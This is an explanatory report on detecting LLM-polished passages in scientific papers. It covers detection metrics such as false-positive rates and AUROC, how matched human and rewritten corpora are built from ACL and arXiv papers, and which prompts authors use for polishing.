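# Detecting LLM-rewritten passages in scientific papers with matched human and rewritten text

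## What is an LLM-rewritten passage, and how is detection measured?

An LLM-rewritten passage is text that a person wrote and a large language model (LLM) then reworded. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the words before it. Its developers train it on a very large amount of existing writing, and it produces text by picking one likely word after another. LLMs, such as those behind ChatGPT, can also follow an instruction in ordinary language, called a prompt. A scientist who pastes in a clumsy paragraph with the prompt "Please polish the following text" gets back a paragraph that makes the same claims in smoother English.

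Such requests are common. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two thirds of the writing requests asked the model to work on text the user supplied. Scientists also seem to typically use LLMs to improve their own prose rather than to produce whole passages (Miletić and Falk, 2026, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*). Published papers rarely show which paragraphs an LLM rewrote, so researchers have tried to identify them from the wording alone.

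### From untouched text to generated text

A model's role in a passage can range from none to writing all of it. Grammar correction changes a comma, a spelling or a verb ending. Polishing replaces words and phrases to make the text read better, while keeping its meaning. A paraphrase may leave hardly any of the original wording. A model writes generated text from a title, an outline or the surrounding paper, without a human draft of the passage.

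The boundaries between kinds of LLM editing are not sharp. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Content and Expression*, separate polishing, which changes words and sentences, from restructuring, which reorganises the content to improve its logical flow. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), written by a working group of scholarly publishers, instead separates language refinement from writing or drafting, which includes both generating text from a prompt and using AI to "significantly expand on or rewrite text". The document gives no threshold for "significantly", so the same polishing request could fall into either category depending on how much the model changes.

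Researchers do not agree on what counts as machine-generated text. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) compared published definitions. One covers anything a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a paragraph in which a machine corrected one comma. Another covers only content that an LLM generated.

Most detectors label text as either human or AI, which works poorly for text that falls between the two. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, every word has one author and there is a boundary to find. Thai and colleagues contrast this with a paragraph that a model has paraphrased. Even if the model replaced every word with a synonym, the ideas would still come from the person, and neither label would be right for any single sentence. Bao and colleagues similarly treat content and expression as separate dimensions.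 A polished passage has human content and machine expression, so a single label can describe only one of them.

Evidence suggests that LLM editing changes a text's style in different ways from LLM generation, rather than producing a weaker version of the same changes. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) measured 14 features of style in human, generated and edited texts from five domains, including scientific abstracts. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning that it spread its word use more evenly. Editing raised variety only slightly and lowered entropy. Its main effect was to reduce the share of content words, a feature that did little to distinguish generated text. The edits came from three open-weight models, and one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, raised entropy instead, so the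 exact pattern probably depends on the model.

A yes-or-no detector also gives little indication of how much a model changed a text. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) used five LLMs to polish 300 human texts to different degrees and ran twelve detectors on the results. One detector, built on the language model RoBERTa, flagged 48% of the texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing.

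Some researchers therefore replace the label with a degree of editing, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much a text differs from its human original. They can compute it by counting the changed words or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Thai and colleagues use the distance between the embeddings of the original and edited versions. *MixDetect* (2026) splits the degree of editing into how much of the text a model edited and how heavily, because a light edit of the whole text and a heavy edit of a few sentences can produce the same number.

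### Why real papers carry no labels

To build or test a detector, researchers need passages whose origin they know. Published papers don't provide these, because authors rarely disclose AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on AI use, nearly always requiring disclosure. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed AI help with the writing. In early 2025, their estimated share of AI content was about 40 times the disclosure rate.

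The lack of a disclosure in a recent paper is therefore no evidence that people wrote every word. Disclosure does not help much either, because a note that the authors used ChatGPT to improve readability does not identify which paragraphs it changed. He and Bu's method cannot label individual manuscripts because it estimates a share for a large group of papers, and they state that it cannot distinguish polishing from generation.

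To make a matched pair, a researcher takes a passage from a paper that predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, has an LLM rewrite it, and keeps both versions. The researcher therefore knows which version the LLM wrote, and both versions cover the same topic. Miletić and Falk compared language-processing papers from before and after ChatGPT and found that "embedding" became rarer, while "prompt", "comprehensive" and "subsequently" became more common. This comparison mixes changes in what the field studies with changes in how its members write. In 3,000 matched pairs, the words that shifted in the same way as they had over time were almost all general vocabulary rather than technical terms. This is fairly good evidence linking the change in style to LLMs.

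The human label is slightly less certain than the machine label. Miletić and Falk point out that authors could already use tools like Grammarly before ChatGPT, but expect the effect to be small because those tools mostly correct grammar. The results also depend a good deal on how researchers choose the passages, models and prompts for such pairs.

### Trained and zero-shot detectors

A detector computes a score for a passage and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. Programs that sort inputs into categories are called classifiers, and there are two main ways to build one for this task.

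A trained detector learns from labelled examples. It can be a simple weighted sum of style features, like the 14 that Shan and colleagues used. Stronger detectors are usually made by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5 on scientific passages. They added a small final layer that converts the model's internal representation of a passage into a probability that an LLM wrote it, and trained the model to bring those probabilities as close as possible to the known labels.

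A zero-shot detector needs no labelled examples. It uses a language model to measure how predictable the words in a passage are, usually by perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that occur. Bao and colleagues explain that this should work because training pushes language models towards the common patterns in human writing, so their output tends to be less surprising than what people write. Two well-known zero-shot detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, refine the idea by comparing probabilities from different language models.

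Rewriting weakens the perplexity signal because a polished paragraph expresses a person's unexpected content in a model's predictable phrasing, and perplexity doesn't separate their effects. Saha and Feizi's results are consistent with this. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when the model was asked to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% when it was asked to change 75%.

Zero-shot detectors also struggle with current models on the easier task of detecting prose that an LLM generated outright. Huang and colleagues tested zero-shot and trained detectors on such prose from leading LLMs, using a threshold that wrongly flagged one human passage in a thousand. Binoculars caught 0.1% of the generated passages and Fast-DetectGPT 0.6%, while the trained detector that read the same extracted text caught 92%. The trained detector had the advantage of learning from the same 15 LLMs that produced the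 test passages, and it may do worse on text unlike its training data.

### Precision, recall and the false-positive rate

One number is not enough to describe a detector, as an early experiment with ChatGPT shows. In *Is ChatGPT Involved in Texts?*, Yang, Jiang and Li (2024) ran a detector trained to recognise ChatGPT's answers to questions on 738 human-written conference abstracts and 738 that ChatGPT had polished. It flagged 46 of the polished abstracts and 4 of the human-written ones, so most of its flags were correct, but it missed most of the polished abstracts.

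Precision is the share of flagged passages that are rewritten, here 46 of 50, or 92%. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of rewritten passages that the detector flags, here 46 of 738, or 6%. The false-positive rate is the share of human passages that the detector flags, here 4 of 738, or 0.5%. Some papers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 53%, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

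All these figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the detector catch more rewritten passages but also flag more human ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC) summarises performance over every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen rewritten passage gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The detector that caught 6% of the polished abstracts had an AUROC of 0.79, so its scores were informative, but its threshold was too high for polished text.

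AUROC is useful for comparing how hard two tasks are. Using 14 style features, Shan and colleagues reached 0.98 when distinguishing edited from generated text, but only 0.80 when distinguishing edited from human text. AUROC is a poor guide to practical use because it counts performance at thresholds where a detector would wrongly flag a third or half of human authors.

For that reason, many papers report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The researcher sets the threshold so that only a stated share of human passages exceeds it, then counts how many machine-written or rewritten passages the detector catches. Measuring a very low false-positive rate requires a lot of human text. Huang and colleagues used about 350,000 human passages, so a rate of 0.01% corresponds to about 35 passages above the threshold. With 738 human abstracts, a single false positive gives a rate of 0.14%.

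Papers report detection at different false positive rates, and their detection rates are comparable only when the false positive rate is the same. Bao and colleagues and Shan and colleagues report results at 5%, while Huang and colleagues report them at 0.1% and below. Saha and Feizi consider even 5% very high for a task in which a false positive can lead to an accusation of misconduct.

### What a false-positive rate means in practice

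Suppose a collection holds 10,000 passages, of which LLMs have rewritten 1,000, and a detector catches 65% of those, a realistic rate for a strong detector on familiar data. One version of Huang and colleagues' text detector flagged about 65% of polished scientific prose at a false-positive rate of 0.005%, but only about a third of polished mathematical proofs. The detector in the example finds 650 rewritten passages, and the next step is to count how many of the 9,000 human passages it also flags.

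| False-positive rate | Human passages wrongly flagged | All flagged passages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 1,100 | 59% |
| 1% | 90 | 740 | 88% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | about 651 | 99.9% |

At a 5% false-positive rate, about four in ten flagged passages are false alarms. The total of 1,100 flagged passages is also misleading. It is close to the true 1,000 only because the 450 false alarms roughly offset the 350 rewritten passages that the detector missed.

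The general formula is precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of passages that are rewritten, *r* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Precision therefore depends on how common rewriting is, and nobody knows that for real papers. If LLMs had rewritten only 100 of the 10,000 passages, precision would be 12% at a false-positive rate of 5%, 40% at 1% and 98% at 0.01%.

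Half the passages in a test set of matched pairs are rewritten, so a detector's precision is higher there than in a collection where rewritten passages are rarer. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a detector on polished abstracts. In the test, it caught 99.5% of the polished abstracts with a precision of 91%, but it wrongly flagged about 10% of the human ones. In the collection of 10,000, it would flag about 995 rewritten passages and 914 human ones, for a precision of 52%.

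For simplicity, the example keeps the detection rate at 65% throughout, but a stricter threshold normally lowers the detection rate. Huang and colleagues' detector, which uses images of the typeset passage, caught 92% to 93% of passages generated by leading models at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and somewhat over 82% at 0.01%.

### History: paraphrase corpora before and just after ChatGPT

Researchers were collecting machine-rewritten academic text before ChatGPT existed, mainly because of plagiarism. Plagiarists could evade text-matching software by running someone else's paragraph through a "word-spinning" tool such as SpinBot or SpinnerChief, which swaps words for synonyms. By 2020 ordinary classifiers could easily recognise SpinBot's output. Later corpora used language models such as BERT to replace words, which made the paraphrases harder to spot.

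Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022), in *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, moved on to GPT-3 and T5, which could rewrite whole sentences. They paraphrased passages from research papers on arXiv, student theses and Wikipedia. They chose paraphrases from several candidates, looking for those that kept the meaning while sharing as few words as possible with the source. This suits the study of plagiarism, but an author who is only polishing a text has no reason to avoid the original words.

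Human readers saw one text at a time and judged whether it was original. They were right 82% of the time on SpinnerChief's paraphrases and 53% on GPT-3's, while guessing would give 50%. The best automatic detector, GPT-3 itself, reached an F1 score of 66% on GPT-3's paraphrases. None of the detectors had trained on paraphrases of that kind, so the result is best read as showing how poorly prepared the detectors of 2022 were.

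Yang and colleagues' dataset, first submitted for publication in July 2023, was an early attempt to study polishing rather than plagiarism. It pairs 6,050 abstracts from language-processing conferences of 2018 to 2022 with versions that ChatGPT produced from one short prompt asking it to polish the sentences. For each pair, Yang and colleagues computed a "Polish Ratio", an early measure of the degree of editing, from the share of words that ChatGPT had changed. They then trained a model to predict the ratio from one abstract alone. The median prediction was around 0.5 for polished abstracts and 0.65 for text that ChatGPT had generated outright. They suggested treating anything above 0.2 as a sign of ChatGPT's involvement, but the human abstracts that their detector had wrongly flagged averaged about 0.3, so this rule would have flagged many of them again.

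## How are matched human and rewritten passages produced?

Yang and colleagues made their matched pairs of human and rewritten passages from conference abstracts, using a single prompt. Later corpora differ from theirs in almost every detail. These details matter because a detector learns whatever separates the two sets of texts, so ideally the rewriting is the only difference between them. If stray line numbers survive in the human versions and the rewriting model removes them, a detector can score well just by looking for line numbers.

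### From conference paper to labelled pair

Miletić and Falk took their passages from the ACL Anthology, the open-access archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They started from an existing collection of about 73,000 papers, whose creators had extracted the text from PDFs with GROBID, a program that converts scientific PDFs into structured text. The collection stopped in September 2022, lacked some older papers, and had no text for others because the extraction had failed or the PDF was missing.

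To update the old collection, Miletić and Falk used the Anthology's bibliography file, which is the most complete list of its papers. They compared the file's citation keys with those in the collection to find the missing papers, worked out each PDF's web address, downloaded the PDFs and ran GROBID on them. They dropped any paper that still had no text. The updated corpus holds about 99,000 papers up to the end of 2024.

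They made the matched pairs from the papers of 2022:

1. They drew 3,000 papers at random.
2. From each paper they drew one paragraph of at least 100 tokens (words, numbers and punctuation marks). They chose among the opening paragraphs, so most of the text comes from introductions.
3. For each paragraph they drew one of ten prompts at random. They had collected the prompts by asking colleagues and students how they use LLMs to improve their writing.
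4. GPT-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT's early model that programs can call directly, rewrote the paragraph.
5. They stored both versions, which gave 6,000 labelled paragraphs, half of them human and half rewritten.

A "paragraph" in this corpus is a window of five consecutive sentences, so it need not match a paragraph on the printed page.

Miletić and Falk published their work in 2026 but used GPT-3.5 because it was the most widely available and commonly used system when most of the papers in their corpus appeared. They note that researchers could use GPT-4 or Claude by the end of 2024. They wanted to find out whether LLMs explain the change in style between papers from before and after ChatGPT, so they needed a model that researchers had probably used for the later papers. The same choice would be a weakness in a corpus meant to train a detector for papers written today.

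Drawing one prompt at random for each paper adds variety to the corpus with only one rewrite per paragraph, and gives about 300 papers per prompt. But because no paragraph is rewritten with two prompts, part of any apparent difference between the prompts' effects may come from the papers.

### What one pair looks like

Miletić and Falk also asked 20 language-processing researchers to compare original and rewritten paragraphs, and they reproduce one pair as the annotators saw it. The passage introduces neural machine translation (NMT), which is translation by neural networks. This is a close paraphrase, sentence by sentence, with some of the original wording in quotation marks:

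| Original | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| An NMT framework "can naturally include numerous languages", although early studies built systems for only two. | Neural Machine Translation (NMT) frameworks "initially concentrated on" two languages "but now embrace multiple languages". |
| As a result, research on systems for more than two languages "keeps on increasing significantly". | The rise of research on such systems "has been notable". |
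| Recently, "a lot of attention is paid to" multilingual NMT, since one model can then translate between different languages. | Multilingual NMT "has garnered considerable interest", since a single model can then translate "across various languages". |
| A many-to-many method with shared attention and separate encoders and decoders for each language "is presented by" Pan and colleagues (2021). | "A recent development in this area" is the presentation of this method by Pan and colleagues (2021), "which utilizes" the same components. |

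The annotators saw the versions only as text A and text B, and the figure does not label which one was rewritten. It is almost certainly the version on the right, because it contains "initially", "notable", "various" and "utilizes", which all became much more common when GPT-3.5 rewrote the 3,000 paragraphs. "Initially" rose from 12 to 256 uses per million words. The version on the left has small mistakes that a language model would normally correct, such as a missing article before "NMT framework".

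The rewriting model kept the four sentences in the same order and shortened the passage from 86 words to 81. It fixed the grammar, spelled out the abbreviation and replaced plain phrases with more formal ones.

It also changed the meaning in small ways. The original states what NMT frameworks can do, while the rewritten version describes how they developed. The rewrite drops "as a result", which linked the first two sentences. "Recently" described the attention to multilingual translation in the original, but in the rewritten version it describes the 2021 method. An author skimming the new paragraph could easily miss these shifts, so a matched pair has the same topic but only approximately the same meaning.

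This pair probably differs more, and is cleaner, than an average pair in the full corpus. Miletić and Falk ranked the pairs by how far apart the two versions were in style and meaning, probably with the most changed pairs at the top. They then picked 200 by hand from the top 300 for the annotators, leaving out noisy texts, leftovers from the model's replies and formatting that could reveal the source.

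### Three other designs

In *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, Cong and Zhu (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo revise each of 343,461 arXiv abstracts six times. Five revisions each targeted one quality (clarity, formality, objectivity, readability or grammar), and the sixth targeted all five. This produced just over two million rewritten abstracts. The six revisions of each abstract can be compared directly because they start from the same text.

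The six labels record the instructions Cong and Zhu gave the model, which it did not always follow. In the example they print, the model was asked to correct only grammar and syntax, but it rephrased most of the sentences and shortened the abstract from 194 words to 172.

In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from the GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude families rewrite 2,000 arXiv abstracts with a short prompt and a long one. The number of models is a little unclear. Geng and colleagues write that they used nine, but their table of release dates has eleven, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025). They name twelve in the appendix, but two of those ran the same version, DeepSeek-V3.2. If all eleven models received both prompts, the corpus has 44,000 rewritten abstracts.

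Since every model rewrote the same abstracts, differences between their outputs can't come from the topic. Several of the models are the small, cheap members of their families, such as GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the selection is narrower than it looks. Authors may well polish their papers with larger models. DeepSeek's own service provides only its latest version, so Geng and colleagues ran the older V3 and R1 through Alibaba Cloud.

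Huang and colleagues built the corpus for their detector, SnapJudge, from LaTeX, the typesetting code used to write most papers with a lot of mathematics. They removed one proof or one paragraph of prose from a paper and marked the gap. They then gave an LLM the rest of the paper and asked it to write the missing passage in the paper's style, at about a given length. The model did not see the original passage, so this report counts its output as generated rather than rewritten text. They assigned each passage to one of 15 models, including ten open-weight models that they ran themselves and five leading commercial models.

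The process produced about 47,000 pairs of proofs and 45,000 pairs of prose passages. The five commercial models wrote only about 12,500 of the rewrites. Each of these cost about three cents, mostly because every request included the source of an entire paper.

Huang and colleagues made the polished passages separately, by giving an LLM a human passage from the training papers, without the rest of the paper, and having it rewrite the passage once for fluency and clarity. This produced 45,956 polished passages in LaTeX. They also built a smaller test set from 1,500 proofs and 1,500 prose passages. Open-weight models reworked each text in three ways, by editing it sentence by sentence, rewriting it as a whole, and writing it again from an outline of its steps.

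| | Miletić and Falk | Cong and Zhu | Geng and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | ACL Anthology, text extracted from PDFs | arXiv abstracts | arXiv abstracts | LaTeX source of arXiv papers |
| Unit | One early paragraph per paper | Abstract | Abstract | Proof or prose paragraph |
| Date of the human text | 2022 | January 2021 to October 2022 | January to October 2022 | 2019 to 2021, with no later revision |
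| Models | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo | 11 listed, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3 Flash | 15 for the regenerated passages |
| Prompts | One of ten, at random | Six for every abstract | Two for every abstract | One each for regenerating proofs, regenerating prose and polishing |
| Size | 3,000 pairs | 343,461 originals, about 2.06 million rewritten versions | 2,000 originals, up to 44,000 rewritten versions | About 92,000 regenerated pairs and 45,956 polished passages |

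### Choosing a cut-off date

The human label depends on the date of the text, so researchers have to decide which date to use. For conference papers, Miletić and Falk looked at the deadline for final manuscripts. The last major conference in their 2022 sample, EMNLP, collected final manuscripts in October, the month before ChatGPT came out.

arXiv is harder because authors can replace a paper at any time. A paper with a 2021 identifier may carry an abstract that its authors polished with ChatGPT in 2023. Cong and Zhu and Geng and colleagues therefore went by the date of the latest update, and Huang and colleagues used only papers that nobody had revised after 2021.

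LLMs could polish a paragraph before ChatGPT was released. Cong and Zhu write that GPT-3 became publicly available only after November 2021. They trained and tested their detectors only on abstracts last updated before the end of that month, less than half of those they had collected. By this standard, the 2022 texts in the other two corpora are slightly less certain to be human-written, although probably few scientists polished their papers with GPT-3.

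A few wrong labels matter more when a detector's false-positive rate is low. If one "human" passage in 10,000 was really written by an LLM, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate is hardly affected. At a rate of 0.01%, however, the mislabeled passages could account for every false alarm allowed. The researcher would then have to raise the threshold to stay within the limit, and the detector would miss rewritten passages it could have caught. Huang and colleagues work at such low rates, and they set their thresholds on human passages from 2018 to 2020.

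Cong and Zhu's stylistic comparison is less careful than their detector training. It covers about 4.4 million texts, seven versions of nearly every abstract from 2021 to 2023. The 2023 "originals" must include some that their authors had already polished, so the comparison probably slightly understates the effect of rewriting.

An early cut-off also has a drawback, because people's writing changes over the years. Geng and colleagues measured this drift by fitting a straight line to each word's frequency in arXiv abstracts from 2015 to 2021 and extending it. For the words they plot, the lines predicted the frequencies in the first ten months of 2022 reasonably well. Gradual drift is manageable over a year or two, but a detector trained on human-written papers from 2019 and applied to papers from 2026 must handle seven years of it, and researchers can no longer collect recent text that is certain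 to be human.

### Splitting by paper, and how much to take from each

A detector's score is meaningful only if the test passages are new to it. If a researcher collects several passages from each paper and divides them at random into training and test sets, many papers will have passages in both. The detector can then learn an author's notation or favourite phrases in training and use them to recognise the test passages, which would not help it with an unfamiliar author.

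Huang and colleagues assign each paper entirely to either training or testing, so no paper contributes passages to both. All their test papers date from 2021, while 98.6% of the training pairs come from 2019 and 2020, so the test passages are also slightly newer than most of the training passages. Cong and Zhu split by date, training on abstracts last updated before October 2021 and testing on those from October and November. Each paper has one abstract, and all six revisions of it stay in the same set as the original, so no paper appears in both sets.

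Keeping both versions of a passage together also prevents the detector from using topic to predict the label. When the training set contains each passage once as human text and once as rewritten text, both labels cover the same topics, so the detector has to rely on the wording. If the training set contained only one version, the detector could learn to associate a topic with a label.

Miletić and Falk took one paragraph per paper, which also keeps long papers from dominating the corpus. Ten paragraphs by the same authors are similar in many ways, so a researcher learns less about writing in general from them than from ten paragraphs by different authors. Each original paragraph is still related to its rewritten version, so Miletić and Falk used a statistical model that gives each paper its own baseline.

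The drawback is narrow coverage. Their pairs come mostly from introductions in one discipline and one language, and contain little of the dense technical prose found in methods sections. Abstracts vary even less in form, though Cong and Zhu's corpus spans eight fields. Physics and computer science made up about 70% of arXiv's papers in 2021 and 2022, while finance had fewer than 2,000. Cong and Zhu trained a separate detector for each field and found higher error rates in the fields with fewer papers. Huang and colleagues took paragraphs from the body of each paper, but their material leans heavily towards mathematics.

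### Near-copies and length

When a model fills a gap in a published paper, it may reproduce the missing passage from memory, so that human text is labeled "AI". To prevent this, Huang and colleagues removed any regenerated passage if more than 10% of its 8-grams (runs of eight consecutive words) also occurred in the original. This removed 0.3% of passages.

That filter would make no sense for polishing, because a light polish should keep many of the author's phrases. The problem with polishing is that a model may return the paragraph almost unchanged. The researcher then labels the text as rewritten even though nearly every word is human, and no detector could be expected to flag it. Claude 3 Haiku stayed closer to the original abstracts with the short prompt than with the long one. Geng and colleagues also found that newer models tended to keep more of the original wording than older ones,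 though they caution that this may only mean the newer models change less. A corpus made with recent models may therefore contain more pairs that barely differ. Keeping these pairs and measuring how much each text was edited is more informative than removing them, which would make a detector look better than it is, because real authors also receive lightly edited text.

A detector can also use length as a shortcut. Cong and Zhu's first five kinds of revision shortened abstracts by about a quarter on average, so counting words could partly separate the originals from the revisions. GPT-3.5 really does shorten text with those prompts, but an author who wants the lost detail back will restore it, which removes the signal. Huang and colleagues reduced the length difference in their regenerated passages by asking for a passage of about a given length, and they discarded the 2.4% of generated proofs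 that had fewer than 50 words.

### Extraction noise

Text extracted from a PDF usually contains errors, such as formulas broken into loose symbols, page headers inserted mid-sentence or hyphens lost at the ends of lines. A model asked to improve such a paragraph will usually correct these errors, leaving them only in the human version. A detector can then use them as a sign of human writing, and it would do badly on clean human text.

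The abstracts in the arXiv corpora avoid noise from PDF extraction because arXiv stores them as text. Miletić and Falk worked from PDFs, and they describe removing noisy pairs by hand only for the 200 they showed to annotators.

Huang and colleagues made the text-extraction noise equal in the human and generated versions of each passage. Starting from the LaTeX source, they placed each version in its own small document with the original paper's settings and macros and produced a PDF. They extracted the text from both PDFs with the same program, so that any damage to the formulas affected both versions equally. This worked for 94% of the pairs. For most training passages, they also put the generated text back into the full paper and produced real pages, to make the detector robust to line numbers and watermarks.

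LaTeX source has its own artefacts. Formulas within a sentence are usually marked with either dollar signs or backslashes and brackets, and models differ in which they use more often, though the printed page looks the same. Huang and colleagues suspect that their detector for LaTeX source relied partly on these differences, because it lost more accuracy than the other detectors on models absent from its training data.

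Optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from an image of the page, can cause the opposite error by inserting symbols that LLMs commonly use into text that people wrote. Human passages then look more machine-like, and the researcher has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms.

A model's reply can also contain text that doesn't belong in a paper, such as an opening line announcing the improved version. To avoid this, Geng and colleagues had the models return the text in a fixed data format without explanations, and Huang and colleagues asked for only the rewritten passage.

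### Originals that the model has already read

The training data of current LLMs probably include most of arXiv, which causes two problems that Huang and colleagues acknowledge. First, an LLM may copy from memory when it rewrites a passage, which their 8-gram filter addresses. Second, a trained detector is usually itself a fine-tuned language model, so its earlier training may have included the human passages. It might then label a passage as human partly because the text is familiar, which would not help with a new paper. Huang and colleagues have no remedy for the second problem and note that it affects all trained detectors.

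Zero-shot detectors treat predictable text as a sign of machine writing, and a passage is more predictable to a model that was trained on it. These detectors could therefore mistake a well-known human paragraph for generated text.

With current models, it is very hard to find originals that are both certain to be human-written and unfamiliar to the model. Text is certain to be human-written only if it predates ChatGPT, and the developers of any model from 2025 or 2026 could have included all of that text in its training. Originals written after the model's training data ended would be unfamiliar to it, but an LLM may have helped write them.

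Published originals also differ from what authors usually give to an LLM. Co-authors, and often reviewers, have already worked on a published paper. An author who wants help polishing is more likely to paste in a rough draft, perhaps written in a second language, which gives the model more to change. Matched pairs from published papers may therefore understate how much LLMs change authors' text in practice. Ideally, the human side would consist of early drafts with known dates, but none of these four corpora contains any.

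## Which prompts do authors use to polish their papers?

The rewritten text in a matched pair depends on the prompt, so dataset builders have to guess which prompts authors use. If they guess wrong, a detector learns to recognise a kind of rewriting that is rare in real papers. The evidence comes from authors' own reports, attempts to infer the prompt from a published abstract with a classifier, and the assumptions built into the datasets. Authors' reports are the most direct evidence, but they come from few people.

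### What authors report

Miletić and Falk took their ten prompts from an anonymous survey. Some are general requests, such as "Improve the following" and "Please polish the following text". Others name what to improve, as in "Please improve the coherence of the text" and "Refine grammar, tone, and readability". Miletić and Falk say the prompts often ask for clarity.

These four examples are three to seven words long, and none of them limits how much the model may change or tells it to keep the meaning. The respondents were colleagues and students of two computational linguists, and they probably know more about LLMs than most scientists do. Miletić and Falk don't report how many people responded or how often each prompt came up. They drew the prompts at random with equal probability, so a prompt that one person uses counts as much in their corpus as one that nearly everybody uses.

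A survey of prompts also gives little information about how authors use the reply. In *Beyond the Human-AI Binaries*, Wang, Xu and Tan (2025) followed three Chinese academics in the United States who write in English as a second language: a doctoral student in the social sciences, a postdoctoral researcher in a technical field, and an assistant professor in the humanities whom they call Mei. From February to May 2024, they interviewed each academic every two weeks and collected 156 pages of chat logs and 76 pages of drafts. All three academics mainly used ChatGPT, and their use ranged from something close to giving orders to a tool to something closer to a conversation about what they meant.

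Mei edited her text in conversation with ChatGPT. She first wrote down her thoughts in rough English that, she said, only she could understand. She then either asked ChatGPT whether it had understood and had it restate her idea, or asked it to "edit to enhance clarity". If the reply changed her meaning, she explained what she had meant and tried again. If the text no longer "sounded human", she told ChatGPT to "edit it but keep my language as much as possible". Sometimes she kept only one word from a generated paragraph.

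Wang and colleagues reproduce one example, Mei's description of her book project. Her draft had three sentences on the topic, goal and method, and a fourth that stated the argument. She found it plain and asked ChatGPT to make it "more tempting". ChatGPT's version of the opening was about twice as long and called the project "groundbreaking". Mei considered the result purple prose. She kept her first three sentences unchanged and rewrote only the fourth, using ChatGPT's word "vibrant" and its more compact phrasing of the relationship between her three subjects.

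A matched-pair corpus would have stored ChatGPT's whole reply as the rewritten version, but Mei kept one reworked sentence out of four. A detector trained on complete replies might well miss that sentence. Mei is only one writer, and a book description is more promotional than a methods section, so her case can't show how common this way of working is. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in *Nature* in which early-career researchers in engineering and the social sciences had often taught themselves to use these tools, so habits probably differ a lot from person to person.

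The OpenAI study of ChatGPT conversations mentioned earlier is much larger, but it covers users in general and doesn't show how scientists word their requests.

The best evidence would be a collection of published papers with their drafts and prompt logs. None of the four corpora described in the previous section includes such logs. Wang and colleagues come closest, since they have logs, drafts and final versions of the same texts. However, they withheld the writers' institutions, specific disciplines and topics, and slightly changed the wording of Mei's final version so that nobody could find it online. They had good reason, because many academics fear that admitting to AI use will damage their reputation, but it prevents outsiders from comparing the logs with what the writers published.

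### What classifiers infer

Cong and Zhu tried to infer the prompts from the abstracts. They had already asked GPT-3.5 to revise each abstract in six ways, so they trained a classifier for each field to sort abstracts into originals and the six kinds of revision. They ran these classifiers on arXiv abstracts from 2023. The table gives each kind's estimated rate in the first and last quarters of the year, and its share of all abstracts the classifiers counted as revised. The shares for formality, objectivity and readability are calculated from the rates.

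| Kind of revision | Rate, early 2023 | Rate, late 2023 | Share of revised abstracts, early 2023 | Share of revised abstracts, late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and conciseness | 1.1% | 5.3% | 45% | 33% |
| Formality | 0.22% | 3.03% | 9.1% | 19.1% |
| Objectivity | 0.06% | 0.53% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Readability | 0.04% | 1.03% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Grammar and syntax | 0.54% | 1.54% | 22% | 9.7% |
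| All five together ("comprehensive") | 0.46% | 4.4% | 19.5% | 27.7% |

Cong and Zhu conclude that authors moved from simple requests towards comprehensive ones. The number of abstracts with grammar revisions still nearly tripled, but the other kinds of revision grew faster.

How much these shares mean depends on how well the classifiers tell the prompts apart. Cong and Zhu tested this on abstracts whose prompts they knew. The classifiers correctly labelled 68% of clarity revisions and 63% of comprehensive ones, but only 24% of readability revisions and 18% of grammar revisions. Picking one of the six kinds of revision at random would be right 17% of the time. The classifiers labelled more grammar revisions as clarity (23%) than as grammar. (Cong and Zhu's text gives 18.46% as the share of grammar revisions labelled correctly, but their table gives 18.28%; 18.46% is the share labelled as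 readability.)

The main reason is that GPT-3.5 did not treat the six prompts very differently. Besides its particular goal, each prompt told the model to refine the text for a leading conference or journal. This is how the same clause came out in the example that Cong and Zhu print:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original | "The purpose of this paper is to unveil the mystery of this behavior" |
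| Clarity | "This paper investigates the reasons behind this behavior" |
| Formality | "This study elucidates the underlying mechanisms of this phenomenon" |
| Objectivity | "This paper aims to clarify this disparity" |
| Readability | "This paper explores why this is the case" |
| Grammar | "This paper investigates this phenomenon" |
| Comprehensive | "This study delves into this issue" |

The grammar version is close to the clarity version, while the formal and the readable versions are easier to recognise.

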